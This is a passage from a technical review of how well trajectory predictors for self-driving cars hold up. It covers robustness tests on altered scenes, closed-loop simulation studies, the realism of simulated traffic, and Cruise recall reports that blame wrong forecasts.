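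The same study trained five copies of a predictor called QEANet on identical data, with different random starting points. The copies agreed about as often as chance on which neighbours improved the forecast. This inconsistency would be harmless for neighbours with almost no influence, but in a similar check on the Motion Transformer, even causal road users were only slightly more likely than others to improve the forecast. Developers regularly retrain their predictors and cannot assume that a new version relies on the same neighbours as the one they tested.

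In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) applied the deletion test to crowded scenes. From about 45,000 WOMD scenes, they set aside the 15% with the largest number of irrelevant road users and trained four predictors on the rest. They then deleted the irrelevant road users from the crowded scenes and tested the predictors on the edited scenes. The average error was 23% higher than in ordinary scenes for Wayformer and 35% higher for Scene Transformer, with the other two predictors in between.

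Unlike the 25–38% from 2022, these figures are real losses of accuracy, but deletion may not be the main cause. A small network that receives neither the map nor the neighbours, and so cannot be affected by a deletion, also did 6% worse on average error and 12% worse on final error. The crowded scenes were evidently harder to predict even without deletion. Navarro and colleagues do not give scores for the same scenes with everyone left in, which would separate the two causes.

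### Bending the road

Another test changes the map. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset and put bends in the road ahead of the vehicle. They moved each map point *s* sideways by an amount that depends on its distance ahead:

$$\tilde s=\bigl(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)\bigr),\qquad f(z)=0\ \text{ for } z<0$$

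The distance *b* was 5 metres, so the road behind the vehicle and just in front of it kept its shape. The function *f* produced a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples. The team moved the surrounding traffic in the same way. If the vehicle was going too fast for the tightest part of the bend, they slowed down its recorded approach to the physical limit

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}$$

where *R* is the radius, *g* is gravity and the friction coefficient *μ* was 0.7. A radius of 20 metres allows about 42 km/h.

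For each scene and predictor, the team searched through 60 bends for the one that put the most forecast points off the road.

| Predictor | Forecasts leaving the road, original | Forecasts leaving the road, worst bend |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

Bahari and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's recent motion usually reveals where it is going, so the predictors had little need to learn from the map. When a bend started just ahead, recent motion gave almost no sign of it, and the predictors often forecast that the vehicle would continue as before. LaneGCN's predictions left the road in only 8% of scenes when the bends were gentle, but in 66% in the worst case. Further training on bent roads reduced the worst-case rate to 46% without losing accuracy on the original scenes.

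Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, reran the test on AutoBots and Wayformer. They averaged over different bends instead of taking the worst, and measured the total distance by which forecast points strayed off the road. Bending the roads raised that total by a factor of 2.4 (AutoBots on nuScenes) to 6.1 (Wayformer on Argoverse 2), so the weakness appears even without searching for the worst case. Penalising off-road paths in training cut Wayformer's total on bent roads by 59% on Argoverse 2 but by only 17% on nuScenes. All the learned predictors in these two studies date from 2022 or earlier, and Alahi worked on both studies.

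### Changing a vehicle's past path

Other experiments keep the road unchanged and slightly alter a vehicle's path over the previous few seconds, using a search to find the small change that most increases the forecast error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on ten combinations of predictor and dataset in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They moved no position by more than a metre and kept speeds and accelerations within the normal range for the data. The prediction error still rose by about 150%, and 62% of the changes shifted the forecast by more than half a lane. Smoothing the paths and adding randomly altered ones to the training data reduced the error on altered paths by 28%.

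A metre is a generous limit, however. A car 1.7 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, has one metre to spare on each side. If it moves that far, its wheels reach the lane marking, and a careful human driver would also expect it to change lanes. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) raises the related problem that earlier methods could alter a path so much that the vehicle was committed to a different manoeuvre. In such cases, a changed forecast may be correct.

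In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to ensure that a real car could drive every altered path. Prediction error still rose by more than 50%.

Random changes do far less harm. *Super Agents and Confounders* added random noise to the input paths, and the errors of two nuScenes predictors changed by about 1.5% and 2% at the higher noise level. Ordinary sensor jitter is therefore unlikely to produce the damaging changes by chance, although another driver could still cause one on purpose.

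### Replacing clean tracks with real ones

Real perception errors, such as missed vehicles and swapped identities, differ from random jitter. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) fed such errors into two predictors, LaPred and AgentFormer, on nuScenes. They matched each detected vehicle to a real one within two metres. Their main score, a forecasting precision, counts missed vehicles, false detections and final errors above four metres as failures. The average error covers only the vehicles the detector found.

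| Source of the tracks | LaPred: precision | LaPred: average error | AgentFormer: precision | AgentFormer: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 1.21 m | 0.343 | 1.89 m |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0.730 | 1.35 m | 0.317 | 1.93 m |
| Camera-based detector and tracker | 0.198 | 1.89 m | 0.055 | 3.48 m |

Mistaken identities reduced accuracy only slightly on average, as in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), where a real tracker caused a slight overall drop but visibly worse forecasts in crowded scenes with identity switches. Most of the loss came from the detector, which missed roughly 65% of the vehicle positions it should have reported, going by the published error counts. These results are therefore weak evidence about a robotaxi that also has lidar. Even for the vehicles the detector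 found, the average error rose by 56% for LaPred and 85% for AgentFormer. Further training on real perception output did not easily close the gap.

Gaps in a track can also make predictions worse. In *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021), randomly removing up to 60% of past positions raised the miss rate of two learned predictors by 30–40%, even though their training had included such gaps. The miss rate of the paper's own design, which uses a planner to generate candidate paths, rose by only 3.6%.

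Xu and colleagues then replaced the stored map with one that software built from the car's cameras. LaPred's precision dropped from 0.760 to 0.302. Retraining raised it to 0.499, only slightly above the 0.460 it reached when retrained without a map. But deleting the map from ViP3D, a network that learns detection and forecasting together, left its average error unchanged at 3.54 metres, so it had not been using the map.

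Errors in camera-built maps are still a concern. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out that if the mapping software wrongly reports a sharp turn, the predictor can confidently forecast a car taking it. They give the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each part of the map is, and report that this makes its forecasts on nuScenes more accurate.

### Possible scenes and likely scenes

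Navarro and colleagues warn that in scenes with simulated hostile drivers, a larger error may reflect implausible motion rather than a weak predictor. Deleting road users can also make motion implausible, because the labellers judged only who mattered to the self-driving car. In the altered scene, another car may brake for a pedestrian who is no longer there.

Bahari and colleagues answer the objection best. Their rule-based lane follower stayed on nearly every bent road, which shows that a vehicle could drive them. They also found similar real roads by searching 20,000 map squares from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico), and LaneGCN failed on some of them. However, they showed only selected examples and did not count how often LaneGCN failed.

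The 66% failure rate for LaneGCN cannot replace that count, because it is the share of scenes in which at least one of 60 bends made the predictor fail. If each bend had an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, at least one of the 60 would do so in about 70% of scenes. Real bends are not independent, but the example shows how a low failure rate per bend can produce a high worst-case failure rate per scene.

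Tests on unaltered roads suggest a smaller effect. When Navarro and colleagues held out WOMD scenes with unusual road layouts, the average error of their four main predictors rose by 10–26%. But those layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, so the experiment did not cover sharp bends.

Even a reliable failure rate would not show how often the failures are dangerous. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) finds that most such studies rely on distance errors. Off-road tests are no better a guide to danger. Suppose an oncoming car is rounding a bend and the model predicts that it will go straight. If the bend curves to that driver's left, the predicted path runs harmlessly off the outside of the road, and an off-road test counts an error. If the bend curves to the right, the predicted path crosses into the self-driving car's lane and may make the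 self-driving car brake hard, but the test counts no error unless the path leaves the far side of the road.

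## Does benchmark accuracy carry over to driving? Tests in simulation

The danger of a wrong forecast depends on what the planner does with it, so several teams have connected predictors to planners and let the combination drive a simulated car. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, found that a predictor's benchmark error did not reliably indicate how well the car drove. Waymo's researchers, however, found in 2025 that driving improved as benchmark error fell. If Waymo's result holds generally, a developer can pick a predictor from a leaderboard; otherwise, the top-ranked predictor may not be the one that leads to the best driving.

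### How a forecast changes the traffic

Suppose the self-driving car is again waiting to turn left across the path of the oncoming car that signals right. One predictor gives "go straight" a probability of 0.10, so the self-driving car slows down, and the oncoming driver sees this and carries on. Another predictor leaves "go straight" out, so the self-driving car enters the junction and the oncoming driver brakes hard. Each predictor now has to forecast a different movement, which its earlier forecast helped to cause. In a recording, the oncoming car moves the same way whatever the predictor forecasts.

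Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference the dynamics gap. They split each step of traffic into two parts:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=T_1\bigl(s^{\text{car}}_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\bigr)\;T_2\bigl(s^{\text{others}}_{t+1}\mid s_t\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the state of the traffic and *a* is the forecast. *T*₁ describes how the planner turns the forecast into movement, and *T*₂ describes how other road users behave. In a recording, a fixed rule replaces *T*₁ and moves the car along its recorded path whatever the forecast. The dynamics gap is the difference between the real *T*₁ and this fixed rule. The forecast still affects other road users, although it does not appear in *T*₂, because they respond to where the car has gone.

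A simulator restores the real *T*₁ but has to simulate *T*₂, so while it closes one gap, it introduces another between real and simulated road users.

### Eight predictors and two planners

Tran and colleagues ran their tests in SUMMIT, a simulator with real street maps and dense traffic that reacts to the car. They trained their predictors on scenes recorded in the same simulator, so unfamiliar traffic could not explain any mismatch between benchmark error and driving performance. They tested eight predictors in driving, ranging from a constant-velocity model to LaneGCN, one of the networks that failed on bent roads. Two others were too slow to use for driving.

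Each experiment tested every predictor with two planners, running 50 scenarios for each pairing along paths 50 metres long. The simpler planner, RVO, uses a single short-term forecast to avoid collisions. DESPOT searches through many possible futures before choosing an action. Both planners controlled only the car's speed, while separate software steered.

The driving score was an average of safety, speed and smoothness, so smoothness counted as much as safety. Because the car rarely hit anything under DESPOT, the team measured safety as the share of time the car spent within a metre of another road user. The score therefore contains little information about crashes.

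Average error on recorded scenes was not reliably linked to this score. With DESPOT, larger errors tended to accompany better driving, although eight predictors are too few to rule out chance. When the team measured each predictor's error during its own drives instead, lower error was associated with better driving for both planners. They calculated that the dynamics gap explained 77.0% of the inconsistency between benchmark error and driving with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT.

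These percentages are less reliable than they look. They express how far the correlation moved towards a perfect −1 when the team switched from recorded to driven error. The published changes imply that it went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With eight predictors, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant, so the DESPOT result is not significant. The percentages also cannot be shares of a whole, because the same method attributes 70% of the inconsistency for RVO to multimodal forecasts, which brings the total for only two of the four factors to 147%.

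Poor driving may also cause prediction errors. The driven error and the driving score come from the same drives, and a car that brakes abruptly for any reason makes the traffic around it harder to forecast. The dynamics gap is real, but this experiment does not establish how much of the problem it accounts for.

### When a slow forecast is worse than a crude one

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues varied how much time DESPOT had to plan. In real time, the simulator moved forward 0.03 seconds for every 0.03 seconds of computing. They then slowed the simulation by factors of 10 and 30 so that the planner could compute more between steps. The table shows the driving scores for six of the predictors.

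| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours, with surrounding traffic | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

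In real time, the constant-velocity model outperformed every learned predictor. With 30 times as long to compute, the LSTM did slightly better than constant velocity and HiVT did almost as well, so slow computation explains most of the learned predictors' poorer real-time results. But no learned predictor outperformed the constant-acceleration model at any setting, which suggests that their extra accuracy helped this planner little.

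The finding applies mainly to planners that search, such as DESPOT, which calls the predictor repeatedly within one decision, so a delay of 24 milliseconds quickly uses up its time. RVO uses one forecast per step, and its results did not depend on the predictor's speed. A robotaxi that makes one set of forecasts every tenth of a second, as Zoox's does, would have time to run a network like HiVT.

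### Fifty difficult scenes

Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer predictors on 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They picked the scenes using the conflict-point filter described in the first section, and included merges, lane changes, junctions and pedestrian crossings. None of the predictors had been trained on nuPlan.

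The team also built smaller versions of three networks. MTR-Mini, for example, has half the width and half the layers of the Motion Transformer (MTR), and 9.3 million parameters instead of 65.2 million. Another "predictor" supplied the recorded future, so its forecasts were perfect.

The tests paired each predictor with a simple planner, which uses only the most probable path for each road user, and with a contingency planner. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The table reports errors as minADE with six forecasts.

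| Predictor | Error on benchmark data | Error while driving | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
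| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBots | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Simple physics | 2.23–3.89 m | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The learned predictors in the table had errors 53–78% larger in these scenes than on their benchmark data. The change of dataset explains little of this increase, because MTR's error over nuPlan as a whole was only 0.64 metres. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute most of it to the difficulty of the scenes, and think that feedback between planner and predictor may add to it. The benchmark averages therefore understated the errors in the kind of scene where forecasts matter most.

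The simple planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes even with perfect forecasts, so no gain in benchmark accuracy could have prevented them. It penalizes getting close to others, but the reward for making progress can outweigh that penalty. The contingency planner had one collision with the same forecasts. In this test, the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor.

The most quoted result is that MTR-Mini scored 0.850 with the contingency planner, while the much larger original, MTR, scored 0.818. Each scene is 2% of the total, so MTR-Mini's collision rate of 2% means one crash and MTR's rate of 8% means four. If two equally good predictors differed in only three scenes, one of them would do better in all three a quarter of the time. With the simple planner, the two tied on score, and MTR-Mini crashed in two more scenes than MTR. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore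 overstate the result when they write that the small version consistently drives better. Still, removing 86% of the parameters did no clear harm, which is useful to know for anyone who has to fit a predictor into a car's computer.

The other road users in these scenes replayed their recorded movements. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also tests with replayed traffic, because if simulated drivers reacted, a good result might reflect their quality instead of the predictor's. The same reason applies here. Replay also makes perfect forecasts possible, since the recorded future stays true only if nobody responds to the car. But replay leaves out negotiation between road users, so it closes only the part of the dynamics gap that concerns the car's own movement.

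### Do forecasts need to be steady?

The two studies disagree about how much temporal consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next, matters for driving. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the predicted end point moved between successive forecasts, divided by the road user's speed. AutoBots was less consistent than MTR, with a value of 5.46 compared with 2.61. With the simple planner, AutoBots and its smaller version had the two lowest driving scores. In one example, the forecast jumped between different behaviours, which made the car drive jerkily. Consistency mattered much less with the contingency planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance with either of their planners.

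Differences between the planners could explain this. RVO depends mainly on the first part of a forecast, where successive forecasts have had little time to diverge. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and weighs many futures. Bouzidi and colleagues' simple planner plans a whole path, including the steering, around one mode per road user, so the path changes whenever that mode does.

Their evidence is narrow, though, and rests mostly on AutoBots and its smaller version. These two models also gave the lowest likelihood to what road users did, so poor probabilities, rather than unsteadiness, may have caused the harm. The simple physics predictor gave the steadiest forecasts but only matched MTR's score. Unsteady forecasts probably hurt a planner that follows the most probable mode, but neither study shows by how much.

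### Waymo's case for open-loop scores

Baniodeh and colleagues reply to Bouzidi and colleagues and to several other studies with similar findings. Those studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective at once. Any of these differences could affect driving and hide a real link between forecast error and driving quality.

The Waymo team therefore kept the architecture fixed. They trained 84 networks, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets spanning more than a hundredfold range. They then briefly trained each network further, using the same amount of computing for each, to plan a path for the self-driving car along a given route.

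Each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds, with some road users replayed and others controlled by a model that had learned to imitate people and could react. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible paths for the car. Software picked one by minimising

$$\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\text{ADE}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\Bigl(\text{Progress}(y_i)-\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\text{Progress}(y_j)\Bigr)$$

over the *R* = 128 paths. The first term favours a path close to all the others, and the second favours one that gets further along the route. The car followed the chosen path for a tenth of a second, and the process started again.

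The weight α controls how assertively the car drives. The team adjusted it for each network so that all the networks had a similar ratio of drives that covered much more distance than the human driver to drives that covered much less. Otherwise, a network might have appeared safe only because the car hardly moved.

As training compute grew, the number of failed drives fell along a smooth curve, much as the training loss and the distance errors did. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can serve as a good proxy for closed-loop performance. This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, and it is a good reason for a developer deciding whether to enlarge an existing design to trust the open-loop loss.

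What this result means for safety depends on how failure was defined. A drive failed if the car caused a collision, or if it went significantly further or less far than the human driver had. A car that waits behind a cyclist when the human driver overtook could therefore fail without endangering anyone. Suppose a small network fails 1,000 drives, 100 because of collisions and 900 because of the distance travelled. If a larger one fails 800, of which 110 are collisions, the published measure improves by 20% while collisions rise by 10%. The team published only the total, so nobody outside Waymo can check whether collisions fell too. They probably did, since large networks improved on every other measure.

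The experiment also did not connect a predictor to a separate planner. After the extra training, each network produced only the car's own path. The result shows that a network that imitates traffic better also imitates a human driver better, but not that better forecasts of other people make a planner safer.

The team's fitted curve levels off at a number of failures that further compute does not remove, whereas a pure power law would eventually fall almost to zero. The team suspects that the remaining failures come from the limited data and the basic description of each scene that the networks receive. It also cautions that its range of compute is too small to establish that driving follows a power law.

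### Scores for the car's own path

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers more architectures, but it concerns the paths planners choose for their own car, not forecasts of other people. It collects published results for systems tested on two benchmarks. NAVSIM takes a single four-second path for the car and checks it against replayed traffic. Bench2Drive lets the car drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, among road users that react.

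NAVSIM does not score distance from the recorded path. Its main score combines rules:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying in the drivable area. A serious violation of either reduces the score to zero. TTC is time to collision, C is comfort and EP is progress along the route. The table compares how different open-loop scores rank the systems with how Bench2Drive ranks them. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first row measures error, where lower is better, so a good proxy would have a value near −1.

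| Open-loop score | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area only | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision only | 8 | 0.59 |
| No collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

The figure for distance seems to be a mistake, since the seven pairs of results in the paper give −0.14. Neither value differs significantly from zero, so the conclusion that distance from the recorded path did not predict driving performance still holds. A score based on consequences predicted performance far better, even though it also uses replayed traffic.

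All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, which leaves little to rank, so the low value for this measure does not mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalty for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't fit, because by their own description the version of the benchmark used for these eight results reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. SafeDrive's place may partly be noise, since the same system's score can vary by about 5 points from run to run and the fourth-placed system was 7 points ahead.

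Closed-loop scores are biased towards progress. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, points out that replay fixes how far the car gets, so only closed-loop tests can reveal a trade-off between progress and safety. Its closed-loop test could not distinguish between two planners, whose overall scores differed by 0.02. When a single score combines progress and safety, a bolder system and a more cautious one can get the same score while posing very different risks.

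### What driving networks represent before a crash

A good closed-loop score doesn't show whether the car anticipated other people or followed habits that usually work. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for forecasts inside networks that output only driving actions. They trained small networks on increasing numbers of WOMD scenes, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. When the imitation network's training set grew from 100 scenes to 80,000, its vehicle collision rate on new scenes fell from 18.3% to 7.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came within the first 10,000 scenes.

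The team used a linear probe to find out what a network represented. They trained this simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal numbers, which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In drives that ended in a collision, the signal for squares close to the car became clearly stronger only in the final second. A car moving at 14 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time, but needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

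This result may overstate how often the network recognises other vehicles too late, because the team examined drives that ended in collisions, which a network that noticed the other vehicle in time would usually have avoided. Comparing these drives with near misses would give a better idea of how often late recognition happens. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and this one decoded the imitation network's forecasts poorly even in ordinary driving.

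Jeon and colleagues ran two further tests that are more informative. In the first, they removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, but the networks left the road more often. This resembles the results of the deletion tests on predictors, and the effect shrank with more training data. In the second, they altered a network's internal representation of one vehicle to change that vehicle's expected position, then used a second probe to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a larger model that predicts the movement of several road users.

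Internal forecasts therefore influence the plan, at least in these networks. This matters for systems like Tesla's, where engineers can extract a forecast but cannot assume that the car uses it. However, the team in this experiment read the plans with a probe and did not let the altered networks drive.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. In a hypothetical example, two predictor designs, A and B, each have a small and a large version. B's probabilities are worse than A's, so the planner often ignores the path that matters.

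| Predictor | Benchmark error | Failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1.0 m | 8% |
| A, large | 0.8 m | 6% |
| B, small | 0.9 m | 14% |
| B, large | 0.7 m | 12% |

Within each design, the larger version has a lower error and fails less often, as in Waymo's study. Across all four predictors, however, the rank correlation between error and failures is zero, much as Tran and colleagues found. The predictor with the lowest error fails twice as often as the one that fails least. The comparison within a design is relevant to a company enlarging its own design, and the comparison across all four is relevant to anyone comparing entries on a public leaderboard.

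The size of the difference in prediction error also matters. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with the contingency planner did not get noticeably worse until the error in simulation reached about 1.3 metres, and that predictions from simple physics gave the worst score with that planner. But they also found that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard, and nothing in these studies suggests that so small a difference would affect the driving.

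Distance errors also ignore the probabilities attached to forecasts, which planners use. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) tested three predictors with one planner in nuPlan, with traffic that reacted. HAICU had larger distance errors than the other predictors but was better calibrated, so its stated uncertainty matched its real errors more closely. It had the best closed-loop score when the car planned eight seconds ahead. Constant-velocity prediction remained competitive, probably because many nuPlan scenes consist almost entirely of steady driving.

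*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) similarly reports that planners succeeded more often when training had greatly improved a predictor's calibration, but small improvements made no noticeable difference, and the safer plans took longer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an open-loop score that changes the weight given to accuracy and to the variety of forecasts depending on the scene. Such scores might track driving performance better than minADE does, but this still has to be checked in driving simulations, and the results depend on the simulated traffic.

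### How realistic the simulated road users are

The main public test of simulated traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a simulator is given one second of a WOMD scene and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in it. The rules require separate models for the self-driving car and the other road users, so that in principle a developer could test new driving software against the same traffic.

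Each scene has only one real future, so the scoring software uses the 32 simulated versions to build a histogram for each of several features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurs. It then calculates how likely the recorded value is under each histogram. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods, with collisions carrying a quarter of the weight, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

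On the 2025 version, traffic that holds its speed and direction scores 0.40, and the model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scores 0.71. SUMO, a simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules, scored 0.65 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The differences among the top scores are small and hard to interpret.

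In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score with artificial entries. One copied the recorded paths exactly, except that all collisions and departures from the road were removed. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. It ranked so low because the score rewards simulated drivers for reproducing false accidents in the recordings. Of the recorded paths Cornelisse sampled, 4.2% contain a collision and 16.3% leave the road, nearly all because of labelling errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a case where noise in the recording made a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road, so simulated drivers that stayed clear of it lost points.

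The score also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. When Cornelisse added a collision at every moment of one of 32 versions, the score barely changed. Adding one brief collision to each of the 32 versions lowered it from 0.82 to 0.57.

Simulated drivers trained by imitation crash far more than people do. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when SMART, a model trained by imitation, controlled every road user in nine-second scenes, 6.1% of them collided. At that rate, each would collide about once every two and a half minutes. The paper's own drivers learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves, with 30 minutes of human driving as a guide, and only 0.2% collided. Neither kind is ideal for testing a predictor, because SMART's drivers have accidents that people would avoid, while drivers trained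 to avoid every collision may not make human mistakes.

The choice of simulated traffic can even change which planner scores higher. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based drivers, which stay in the middle of their lane and only adjust their speed, with learned ones that can change lanes and cut in. On hard scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The learned traffic is probably closer to real driving, but it may also favor Diffusion Planner. Both use diffusion models, and a planner may do better among drivers that resemble it.

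Switching from replayed to reactive traffic also changes the scores. In a comparison in *MDG* (2025), Diffusion Planner scored 89.9 with replayed traffic and 82.8 with nuPlan's rule-based reactive drivers, while PDM-Closed lost less than a point. Diffusion Planner's drop is larger than most of the differences between predictors in Bouzidi and colleagues' table.

### Rare events in simulated traffic

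Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 signals right and then goes straight. If a simulator reproduces this behaviour at the right rate, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 32 versions of a scene will include it. A simulator in which nobody ever does it would receive almost the same realism score. The challenge also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts.

A simulator may leave out the same behaviours that the predictor fails to expect. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) notes that most early entrants built their simulated drivers on existing motion prediction models. If the predictor and the simulated drivers learned from the same recordings, and few drivers in those recordings signal a turn and then go straight, the predictor will not expect this and the simulated drivers will not do it, so the self-driving car will turn left safely in every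 test. Using simulated drivers that react to the car does not solve the problem, because they react only in ways learned from the recordings.

The number of drives also limits what a simulation test can show. A system that had no collisions in 50 scenes could still have a true collision rate of nearly 6% in such scenes, since a rate that high would produce no collisions about one time in 20. Waymo can reduce this uncertainty by running far more simulations than a university team can, but more drives do not correct a simulated driver whose mistakes are too rare or of the wrong kind.

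Engineers can partly avoid this problem by scripting the event. They can make the oncoming car go straight in every run, vary its speed and distance, and record when the self-driving car fails to stop. Such a test can reveal a predictor that drops the "straight" mode, or a planner that fails to account for it. It does not measure how many real drivers behave this way, and it covers only the events engineers thought to script.

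## Prediction failures and crash records on public roads

Simulations contain only the events that engineers script or that simulated drivers produce. Two kinds of public record describe what has happened on real roads. The first is the recall report that a developer in the United States must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after finding a safety defect. In four of these reports, the developer blamed a wrong forecast. The second is the crash rate of a whole fleet, which researchers compare with that of human drivers.

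Robotaxis rarely return to a workshop for a recall. The companies own their vehicles, and in all four cases they had updated the software before filing the recall report. They also write the reports themselves, so the stated causes are the developers' own accounts. In three of the four reports, they left the cause field blank and mentioned the wrong forecast under other headings.

### A speeding car in the right-turn lane

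On June 3, 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 64 km/h (40 mph), in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 40 km/h (25 mph). According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise car predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

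This resembles the earlier example of the oncoming car that signals right. But here the software braked in case of a right turn, which left the car in the way of a driver going straight.

The Prius's lane suggested a right turn, but the car was unlikely to turn because it was moving too fast and still not braking near the junction. On a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the friction limit used in the bent-road tests gives a maximum speed of about 30 km/h. A car doing 64 km/h would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared for 25 metres to slow to that speed.

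Cruise told NHTSA that its car had to decide between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. It also said the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, so the car did have a better option. Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and shrank the service area until a new release with better prediction was ready on July 6.

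WOMD includes unprotected turns in San Francisco and probably some drivers who go straight from a turn lane, but it is less likely to include a crash like this one. Cruise reported one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, and WOMD has 103,354 clips of all kinds. Even a clip of this exact event might not hurt a predictor's score, because minADE would be small if one of the predictor's six forecasts had the Prius going straight, no matter how much probability it gave the right turn.

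### A bus that hid its own front section

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car's software initially detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and take the rear section with it, as Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

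Cruise called this a prediction problem, but it could equally be called a perception problem, because the software had already misjudged what the front of the bus was doing before it forecast anything. It also gave more weight to a section of the bus it could no longer see than to the section slowing directly ahead.

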